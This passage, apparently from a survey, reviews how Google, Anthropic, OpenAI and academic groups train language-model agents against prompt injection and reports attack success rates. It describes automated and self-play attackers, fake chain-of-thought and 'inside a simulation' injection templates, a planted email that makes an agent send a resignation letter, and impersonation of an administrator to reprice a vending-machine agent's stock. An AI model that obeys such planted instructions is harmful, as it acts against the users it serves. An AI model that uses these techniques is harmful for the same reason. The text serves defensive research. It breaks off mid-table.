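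A layer that limits what the agent can do answers the objection more directly. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted data, because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. These designs, which include the tool restriction that Debenedetti and colleagues tested, suit only a limited set of tasks. For other tasks, such as answering the day's mail, security still depends partly on how well the model itself resists injected instructions.

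## Adversarial training in production models: Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT Atlas

StruQ and Meta-SecAlign left out the search for new attacks mainly because it took too much computation. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have far more computing power and sell agents that read their customers' email and browse the web. All three now train commercial models to resist injected instructions, but have published very different amounts of detail about their methods and results.

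### Automated attacks on Gemini

The fullest account comes from Google DeepMind. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) simulate a user who asks Gemini to summarise the latest email or a calendar invitation. An attacker has written part of that email or invitation to try to make Gemini send out private information from earlier in the conversation, such as the user's passport number.

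The attacker doesn't know the number or the earlier conversation, so the same planted text must work in many conversations. The attack success rate is the share of held-out conversations in which the best text found extracts the private information. Nasr and colleagues' search had an easier goal because it could produce a new injection for each case.

Shi and colleagues used three automated attacks to find these texts:

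- In the actor-critic attack, one model writes an injection, Gemini returns the probability that it would make the attacker's tool call, and a second model suggests improvements.
- Beam search starts with a plain request and adds random tokens, keeping those that raise the same probability.
- TAP, the rewriting attack that StruQ's developers also used, needs only Gemini's responses. Because an injection either triggers the exact tool call or fails, Shi and colleagues ranked the failures by how many edits would turn Gemini's response into the intended call.

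In every scenario, at least one of the three attacks had a success rate above 70% against Gemini 2.0 without defences. Finding a highly effective injection cost less than $10.

### Turning attacks into training data

Google used successful attacks to train Gemini 2.5, a process that Google DeepMind (2025) calls "model hardening". Shi and colleagues built the training data as follows:

1. They generated a large set of conversations with different tools, histories and kinds of private information.
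2. They ran the three attacks and gave the results to a fourth, in which a language model adapts successful injections to new scenarios. This produced many thousands of varied injections that worked.
3. For each successful injection, they ran the model again with a warning after the untrusted data, telling it not to reveal private information. They kept the responses in which the attack failed and a classifier judged that the model had done what the user asked.
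4. They fine-tuned the model to give these responses, and also trained it with reinforcement learning.

Wallace and colleagues produced their training responses in much the same way, with an extra system message. Because the model writes the responses itself, training changes its style as little as possible, which also mattered for Meta-SecAlign. Gemini 2.5 sometimes warns the user about the attack, whereas Chen and colleagues' ideal model would not.

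The injections come from a search rather than a template, so they are stronger and more varied than StruQ's. But Shi and colleagues generated the fine-tuning set in advance, so the injections did not adapt as the model's weights changed, unlike the attacks in PGD training.

### How much Gemini improved

Shi and colleagues then repeated the three attacks on Gemini 2.5. The table gives Google DeepMind's own results for the Flash versions of both models, without external defences. Finding the best injection took about 500 to 125,000 queries.

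| Scenario | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Beam search, which relies on random tokens, almost stopped working, but attacks in ordinary language remained effective. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, and the TAP attack succeeded far more often with the calendar. The calendar's absence from the training data cannot fully explain this difference, because the actor-critic attack's success rate fell more with the calendar than with email.

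Shi and colleagues had first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts that involved five tools absent from the training data and contained injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. The injections' success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They acknowledge that, without the adaptive tests, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the two models differ in other ways. Gemini 2.5 is more capable, and Shi and colleagues suspect that this made it easier to attack in ordinary language. But they used the same three attack methods for training and testing, which favours the trained model. Nasr and colleagues' search, a different method, succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in every case.

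Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss of general ability, and present this as a counterexample to the view that adversarial training always makes a model worse. They cite Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 1392, level with other leading models, on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote on chatbots' answers. They did not compare the model with a version of Gemini 2.5 that lacked the training, so there could still be a small loss.

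In the calendar scenario, the warning from step 3 protected the model much better than the training did. TAP succeeded in 94.6% of cases against Gemini 2.5 without the warning, 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 with it, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with it. However, a user may want the assistant to share private information with someone, and a standing warning would interfere with that. Shi and colleagues also think the warning probably works better in their simple test, where the attacker needs only one tool call, than against more complex attacks. They regard adversarial training as necessary but not sufficient. Google adds other defenses to Gemini, including classifiers that look for injections, removal of suspicious links and requests for the user's confirmation.

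### Claude in the browser

Anthropic trains Claude against injections with reinforcement learning. It described the method in a November 2025 post, when it released Claude Opus 4.5 and made its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, available to more users. During training, the model encounters injections in simulated web content and earns a reward when it identifies the malicious instructions and refuses to comply. The post does not explain where the injections come from or whether they adapt as the model improves, so it is hard to judge how close this training comes to solving the min-max problem.

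Anthropic also published results from its own automated attacker, which tries and combines many techniques known to work.

| Model | Model alone | With the old safeguards | With the new safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The attacker has 100 attempts in each simulated environment, but the percentages measure the share of all attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments where at least one did. They are therefore closer to a per-attempt success rate than to ASR@100. If the 100 attempts were independent, a 1.4% success rate per attempt would mean a 76% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but it could still be far above 1.4%.

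Most of the protection in this table comes from outside the model. The new safeguards are classifiers that scan all untrusted content, plus an improved way of guiding the model after they detect an attack. Attacks succeeded much less often against the older Sonnet 4 with these safeguards than against Opus 4.5 without them. Among the models without the new safeguards, Opus 4.5 did best, which is consistent with better training. But Anthropic did not publish a comparison with a version of Opus 4.5 that lacked the injection training, so the size of that training's effect is unknown.

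Anthropic's later post *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes further work on the detectors. When a detector flags the result of a tool call, the software warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user before acting. The system also verifies actions before they run.

### The ChatGPT Atlas loop

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, a model views web pages and clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company finds new attacks on this agent and trains against them:

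1. OpenAI trains a language model with reinforcement learning to write injections that make the agent do something harmful, such as sending an email or making a bank transfer.
2. While the attacker is still working on an injection, it can send a draft to a simulator. The simulator runs the agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version. Reinforcement learning then favours whatever led to successful attacks.
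4. OpenAI trains an updated agent against the best attacker, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. The agent learns to ignore the injection and continue with the user's task.
5. OpenAI releases the updated agent to users and continues looking for attacks.

In one attack found this way, an email in the user's inbox tells the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the letter. Some attacks take tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because it can handle such tasks, where the attack's success or failure is clear only at the end.

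The attacker also has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users. OpenAI hopes that this access and its computing power will let it find attacks before anyone else does. It uses the attack records to improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the prompt, and it can add techniques seen in real attacks to the loop.

This is much closer to the min-max problem than training on templates is, because the attacker works against the agent in use and OpenAI attacks the agent again after retraining it. But OpenAI published no attack success rates with the post, from either before or after training. It reported that the attacker found strategies missing from its human testing and outside reports. This is evidence that the search works, but not that the retrained agent would resist the attacks a new search finds. OpenAI expects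 that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully solved.

### IH-Challenge

OpenAI has published much more about a related experiment on GPT-5 Mini, a smaller model. *IH-Challenge* is a set of training tasks for the instruction hierarchy, which now has a separate level for the application's developer between the system message and the user. The hierarchy has a formal definition. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the system message to tool outputs. Then

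Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any response in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Suppose the system message tells the model not to reveal a PIN. If the user asks for an answer in Spanish, the model can follow both instructions. If the user asks for the PIN, the model can't follow both, so it ignores the user's request.

Taken literally, this rule does not cover every injection. An assistant can both summarise the day's mail and forward the bank's message, so the two instructions are compatible unless a higher level forbids forwarding. Wallace and colleagues' original definition avoids this problem because it also requires the model to ignore lower-level instructions unrelated to the higher ones.

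Each training task has a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for a lower-priority message and a short Python program that checks the response. The tasks are simple, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a certain word, so a failure reflects a mistake about priorities rather than a lack of ability. The researchers used programs because a model in training can learn to exploit the errors of a language model acting as judge.

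At each training step, an attacker model writes a message for the empty slot, tests it on the current version of the defender, and revises it using the program's result until it stops or its budget runs out. The defender then produces several responses to the final message, and reinforcement learning favours those that pass the check. The attacker's weights stay fixed, but its attacks become harder because it tests them on an improving defender. This is the procedure of Mądry and colleagues, except that a language model searches for the attacks instead of gradient steps.

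Some tasks guard against over-refusal by making an allowed request look forbidden. In one, the system message contains a password marked as not confidential. When the researchers left these tasks out, the average robustness score rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score on over-refusal tests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

| | GPT-5 Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
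| Injections resisted, OpenAI's internal agent test | 44% | 100% |
| Attacks resisted, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which a human attacker succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

OpenAI ran all of these tests on the model without detectors. The 100% result comes from a fixed set of attacks, so it is weaker evidence than the result against people, who could revise their attacks. For the test against people, OpenAI recruited 127 remote workers and paid bounties for successful attacks. The workers made an average of 33 attempts per task on the original model and 52 on the trained one. When a second copy of the trained model also checked the responses, the workers succeeded on 7.1% of tasks.

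Training on fresh attacks therefore made the model much harder for people to attack, which static templates had not been shown to do. However, the workers attacked the same kinds of task the model had trained on, not agents that read email. The training also made the model slightly worse at chat, although its scores on science and mathematics tests did not fall.

### A public competition

The developers' own tests differ too much for their results to be compared. The public contest that CAISI described gives a better comparison, because the same people attacked all the models under the same rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports the full results. Gray Swan, a security company, ran the contest, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios and some of their employees co-wrote the paper, so the contest was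 not wholly independent of the developers.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Participants could see the conversation leading up to the injection and knew which action they had to make the agent take. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took this action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

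| Model | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |

These are rates per attempt for models in simulated environments, not for finished products such as Claude for Chrome. Over the whole contest, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The requirement to hide the attack also lowers the rates, even though stealing a passport number does harm whether or not the user notices. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions for its reply.

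As CAISI had reported, capability was a poor guide to robustness. The correlation between them was weak and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 have similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. This supports the claim that developers can train models to be more robust, but it does not show which part of the training is responsible. The study also tested Meta-SecAlign 70B, one of a group of open-weight models that were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models.

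After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 were rare, but they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Testing a strong model with attacks found on weak ones therefore reveals little about the strong model's weaknesses. One template, which tells the agent that it is inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

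The same attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. This may be a real improvement, but Gemini 3 Pro was not in the contest, so nobody had adapted an attack to it. Gemini 2.5 had also looked robust against attacks made for its predecessor.

Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks on that developer's models to support work on robustness. If developers train on these attacks, their models will probably resist similar attacks better than new kinds of attack in later tests.

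### Claude models in 2026

Anthropic reports prompt injection results in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. The results vary widely with the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported the figures for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and later some for Opus 4.8.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
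| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | not needed |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% | |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

An attacker who makes enough attempts can usually hijack the agent in the third row, although the first row alone would make it look as if Anthropic had solved the problem. The coding result for Opus 4.8 looks worse than the one for Opus 4.6, but the tests may not be comparable. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with Shade, an adaptive attacker made by Gray Swan, and a stronger attacker could explain the difference.

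Gray Swan's own benchmarks also show that attacks succeed more often when repeated. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Attacks on competing models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, succeeded up to 92% of the time.

By the summer of 2026, Gray Swan, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI had developed a new benchmark with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Claude models had come close to a perfect score on the previous one, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. On the new benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time with one attempt and 5.5% with 15. For its successor, Opus 5, the rates were 0.2% and 2.0%. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports a rate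 of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol with 15 attempts. The benchmark compares models from different developers, so it probably tests them without the detectors in their products. Its attacks come from a fixed collection, and an attacker who adapted them to Opus 5 might succeed more often.

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic also reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The article describes this as a result for Anthropic's own software, so it may reflect the detectors as well as the model. If the scenarios are a fair sample, an attacker could still succeed in about 2% of such scenarios.

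Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which followed in September, states that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test reported. The card also states that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Of the models tested as agents, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often.

Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same family, shows the opposite pattern. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that it refused about 82.6% of harmful requests when operating a computer, more than Opus 5.5 did. But it was less resistant than Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, mostly when working through a graphical screen. Anthropic ran most of these tests without its production safeguards. The contrast fits Zverev and colleagues' distinction between refusing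 harmful requests and resisting injections.

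## Training the attacker and the defender together

In the ChatGPT Atlas loop, OpenAI alternates between training an attacker and retraining the agent. In self-play, an attacker model and a defender model instead train at the same time, and each learns from competing against the other. In 2026 OpenAI used self-play to build GPT-Red, an attacker that wrote training injections for GPT-5.6. Other researchers have published related methods for much smaller models.

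### A learned attacker in place of gradient steps

PGD treats every picture as a new problem and keeps nothing for the next one, which is affordable because a few dozen steps are enough. Token search is too slow for developers to start afresh for every training example. In self-play, they spend the computation on training an attacker model, whose weights retain what worked in earlier contests. The two models then have separate objectives:

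attacker: max over φ of E[ R_A ]

defender: max over θ of E[ R_D ]

with the injection a drawn from A_φ(· | p, d)

Here A_φ is the attacker model with weights φ, which reads the user's prompt p and the data d and writes the injection. Its reward, R_A, is high when the injection works. The defender has weights θ, and its reward, R_D, is high when it ignores the injection and finishes the user's task. If R_D were always −R_A, this would be the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, with a trained attacker model in place of the inner maximization.

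The substitution can only underestimate the danger. The attacker model can at best find the most damaging injection for every input, so the defender's average loss on its injections is never higher than the true worst-case loss. A defender that withstands the attacker may still be vulnerable to injections the attacker never tried. PGD has the same limitation, but Mądry and colleagues could restart it many times to see how much it missed, and nobody has a comparable check for text.

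### Cycling, forgetting and narrow attackers

Two models trained against each other can also circle a solution without reaching it. Suppose the developer chooses a number u to make the product uv small, while the attacker chooses v, between −2 and 2, to make it large. The developer's best choice is u = 0, because the product is then 0 whatever the attacker chooses. If the pair starts at u = 1 and v = 0 and both take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, they never reach the solution at (0, 0), because each step multiplies their squared distance from it by 1.01. After 100 steps, they have circled it about one and a half times and are 1.64 times as far away as at the start.

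An attacker who recomputes the best v after every move does not cause this problem. The worst-case loss is then 2|u|, and five steps of the same size bring u from 1 to 0. Danskin's theorem describes this case. A learned attacker falls between the two cases because it adapts to the defender gradually.

With injections, cycling might start when the defender learns to ignore fake system messages and the attacker switches to another trick. While the defender is learning to resist the new trick, it forgets how to resist the first, and the attacker can go back to fake system messages. Both models keep changing, but the defender is no more robust than before. The attacker can also forget old skills while it trains against the latest defender.

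The third common failure is a narrow attacker. Reinforcement learning favours attacks that have already succeeded, so the attacker may settle on one phrasing that works and stop trying others. The defender then learns to resist little beyond that phrasing, much as classifiers trained on FGSM learned to resist only FGSM.

### What GPT-Red can see and change

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker with limited control over the defender's environment. The attacker can alter one tool response, such as a search result or the body of an email, or a small set of unprivileged files, such as downloaded market reports. It cannot alter privileged files, such as the one where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent. This matches the inbox example, where the stranger controls only one message.

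GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text of the tool response or file it will alter. It doesn't have the defender's weights, but it can query the defender a limited number of times. After a query it sometimes sees everything the defender did, and often the probabilities the defender assigned to its tokens. An outsider attacking a commercial agent would seldom get that much feedback. GPT-Red's goals include stealing simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory.

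GPT-Red queries the defender using a terminal and a tool that runs the defender. It writes a draft attack to a file and submits the file. The software inserts the draft in the chosen place, runs the defender, and returns the result with comments from language models acting as judges. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again. It can also write programs that test many variants at once. In one exercise, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities.

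The tool adds a second search inside training. Training teaches the attacker general skills, and querying the defender lets it fit a particular attack to that defender. Wallace and colleagues measured how much these queries help an untrained attacker on IH-Challenge, OpenAI's set of instruction-hierarchy tasks. For the same number of queries, revising one attack step by step succeeded more often than making independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

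### The training loop

Both models start from language models that can already reason at length before answering. Each round of self-play then has seven steps:

1. Draw a task, with its conversation and files, and choose a defender.
2. Choose where the attack will go, usually a tool call, and give the attacker a goal that suits the task, together with whatever information the threat model allows.
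3. Let the attacker query the defender and revise its draft until it submits a final attack. Discard the trial runs.
4. Check that the attack and the task are valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue from that point.
6. Compute a reward for each model.
7. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

For indirect injections, the attacker is rewarded if its final attack follows the rules and achieves its goal. The defender is rewarded for ignoring the injected instruction and completing the user's task. These are separate checks, so both models can go unrewarded, as when an email assistant ignores the attack but writes a useless summary. The attacker therefore gains nothing from text that merely confuses the assistant, and the assistant can't earn its reward by refusing to work.

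For direct injections, Wallace and colleagues extended the IH-Challenge tasks, and there the two rewards are often mirror images.

The validity check in step 4 prevents the attacker from winning in ways that no real attacker could, for example by changing how a search tool works. Programs and language models check each attack for such violations, and sometimes also check its length or whether it matches the tool's normal output format. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers still commonly exploited ambiguous rules, so that the scoring program counted a failure even though the defender had behaved reasonably. They also acknowledge that scoring errors and ambiguity sometimes prevent any model from reaching 100% on their tests.

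### Ordinary tasks as a training ground

Self-play on this scale needs many different situations. Wallace and colleagues created them by converting tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models' ordinary abilities. The software pauses the defender partway through a task and lets the attacker edit one designated piece of what the defender is about to read. For example, a task about summarising a web page becomes an injection task, and the defender is still graded on the original goal. Each new kind of ordinary task that OpenAI adds also increases the supply of injection tasks.

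The converted tasks cover web search, email and calendar services, calls to functions that outside developers define, and coding. In other tasks, the attack is an image, such as an advertisement on a web page that the agent views through screenshots. GPT-Red makes these images with OpenAI's image generator. If an image replaces one the user needs, such as a scanned financial document, the new image must keep the original's facts so that the task remains solvable.

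A smaller part of the training covers jailbreaks. A language model scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker is trained to raise this score and the defender to lower it. The checks reject attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for something like a translation of it.

### Why GPT-Red trained against many defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that adding more defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack, made the attacker look for each one's particular weakness, because a single trick no longer earned the reward against all of them. In one run, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and then tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many did not transfer, so the attacker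 had learned to tailor its attacks to individual defenders.

OpenAI uses additional defenders to keep the attacker from specialising. Tramèr and colleagues had also used additional models to train image classifiers, but to prevent gradient masking.

Wallace and colleagues checked for forgetting by testing saved versions of the attacker against earlier and later versions of the defender. Later attackers did better against nearly all of the defenders, which is evidence against cycling. An attacker trained against a fixed defender became good mainly against that defender and was more likely to collapse onto one strategy.

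Using a smaller model from the GPT-5 series, they also compared self-play with two ways to train a defender that need less compute. One used attacks written on request by a frozen language model. The other also gave that model the query tool, much like the method of IH-Challenge. The defender trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests. These tests covered only direct injections, so they do not show how much self-play adds for an agent that reads email.

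During these runs, the attacker's success rate rose whenever it found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist that strategy. Simple attempts to override the system message came first, and more complicated fake chain-of-thought attacks appeared later. These imitate the notes that a reasoning model writes to itself before it acts, and the defender may mistake the planted text for its own earlier reasoning.

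### GPT-Red against people and a vending machine

For the final system, OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it against a range of earlier models and GPT-5.5 itself. The training took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on an internal copy of the scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the post that accompanied the paper. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, by contrast, people had easily beaten the search program.

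Some of GPT-Red's advantage comes from the query tool. An untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better once it could query the defender. GPT-Red did better still, and in a separate comparison it also beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of queries. The two publications describe the measure differently, with the paper calling it an average attack success rate. If the 13% is an average over individual human attacks, it understates what a group of people would achieve with many attempts, whereas GPT-Red could refine its attack before submitting it. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

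A second test used ten data-theft tasks against Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

The most realistic test was against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs built the agent, which talks to customers over Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. It changed the price by posing as a trusted administrator. Since practising on a simulation was enough, hiding the real agent from attackers offers little protection if they can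 build a good copy. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and reported that new safeguards were in testing.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6, a family of three models (Sol, Terra and Luna) released in July 2026, did not take part in the self-play. After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate injections and added these to the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.6. The attacker's weights were fixed at this stage, so the final step resembles Google's training of Gemini 2.5 more than a game between two learning models. The attacks were probably much stronger than Google's, because GPT-Red had trained on this task at great length.

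Wallace and colleagues measured how often each attack succeeded over several trials against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each area (web search, for example) and the whole area of coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each held-out group, and up to 89% in one.

These are good results for attacks chosen to be difficult, and they show that the training generalised to new tasks. But at the lower end of the range, an attack of a kind OpenAI already knew about could succeed almost half the time. The attacks all came from the same attacker as the training set, which favours the defender.

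In another test, GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the copy of the competition, using its query tool. The average success rate was below 4%, and it had fallen with every model since GPT-5.3. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives more exact averages for OpenAI's indirect tests of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, from an August update to the system card. These rates are per attempt, so if attempts on Sol were independent, 20 of them would give a 54% chance of at least one success.

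Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 by replaying attacks that people had written for the competition. None succeeded, though the scoring wrongly counted one as a success. This was a static test, since nobody had written those attacks for GPT-5.6.

Direct injections became much less effective. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of a collection of fake chain-of-thought attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI also reports that Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI changed much else between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of GPT-Red's attacks. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had also contributed to OpenAI's models since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the post.

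OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) tracks the improvement over several versions on two tests of known injections. One covers attacks through connected services such as email, and the other covers stronger attacks through search results and function calls.

| Model | Resisted, connected services | Resisted, search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
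| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

The test with connected services no longer distinguished between models by GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.6 Sol still failed on 9% of the attacks through search and function calls. OpenAI found Sol about as robust to multi-turn jailbreaks as its recent predecessors. This fits GPT-Red's training, which included fewer jailbreaks than injections.

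There is much less evidence on over-refusal. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on tasks designed to reveal it and reported that normal capabilities were unaffected, but neither the paper nor the post gives numbers. Numbers would have been useful because IH-Challenge had shown how easily this kind of training can make a model refuse legitimate requests.

OpenAI ran all of these tests on its own models, and it keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers cannot use it. It published the training method and example attacks, but outsiders cannot repeat the tests without GPT-Red itself. *Climbing the Hill* provides a partial check. It trained a different attacker specifically against GPT-5.6 Terra, and that attacker succeeded within ten attempts in almost half of the cases. GPT-5.6 had learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks far better than this attacker's.

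### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI continued this kind of training for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on OpenAI's own tests and on a benchmark of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's indirect injections succeed, per query | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's attacks succeed, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

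Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections. On indirect injections, its failure rate fell by a factor of 18 against GPT-Red but only by a factor of about three on Gray Swan's benchmark. The first measure counts single queries, while Gray Swan's counts scenarios with at least one successful attack. This difference alone probably can't explain the gap, because if attempts were independent, Astra's failure rate per attempt on Gray Swan's attacks would still have fallen only by a factor of about 3.5. Gray Swan also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, which should have helped it. The more likely explanation is that training against GPT-Red and its successors protects a model best against attacks like theirs.

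In another test from the same system card, OpenAI gave agents a browsing task with a simulated message board, where planted messages encouraged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs, although it had resisted over 96% of GPT-Red's indirect injections. Astra followed them in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to bring out this behaviour, so the 52% is not an estimate of how often it would occur in ordinary use. But the result shows that a model can do well against a strong trained attacker and still obey planted text in an unfamiliar setting.

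### ARLAS and CoER

Wang and colleagues published ARLAS, a joint training method for web agents, in October 2025, nine months before GPT-Red. The attacker inserts injections while the agent works, and both models learn. To prevent forgetting, the agent also trains against earlier versions of the attacker, so it can still face tricks the current attacker no longer uses.

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. The attacker can inject text several times during one task, and it sees the agent's actions but not its private reasoning. If the agent ignores an instruction in the first email, the attacker can write the next email based on what the agent did instead. The rewards come from programs that check at the end whether the attack worked and whether the agent completed the task.

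| Outcome | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fails, user's task completed | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Attack fails, user's task not completed | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| Attack succeeds | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The attacker gets the 0.05 only if its injections were in the right format. When the attack fails, the attacker's reward is the same whether or not the agent finished the task, so the two rewards do not add up to a constant. This makes the training a general-sum game, unlike the min-max problem, where one side loses exactly what the other gains.

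CoER has three stages:

1. Two larger models write attacks that succeed against the untrained agent, and the attacker learns to imitate them. Without this start, the attacker would rarely succeed and would have little to learn from.
2. Attacker and defender train together by reinforcement learning. Each sometimes meets the other's current version and sometimes a saved earlier one, which stays frozen. Some tasks contain template attacks or none at all.
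3. The saved attackers attack two much more capable models. Zhang and colleagues collect runs in which these teachers finished the task safely and fine-tune the defender on 5,760 demonstrations.

Training against saved attackers helps the defender resist old tricks it might otherwise forget, while training against saved defenders gives the attacker a greater variety of behaviour to exploit, as OpenAI's population of defenders does. In a single run before the third stage, the rate of safe task completion was 51.7% without saved opponents, 52.2% when only the defender trained against them, as in ARLAS, and 54.1% when both models did. These differences are small enough that another run might change the order.

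The main test used tasks from AgentDojo and a related benchmark, with 1,187 adaptive cases. The last column is the share of these cases in which the agent finished the user's task without falling for the attack.

| Training | Template attacks succeed | Adaptive attacks succeed | Tasks completed safely under adaptive attack |
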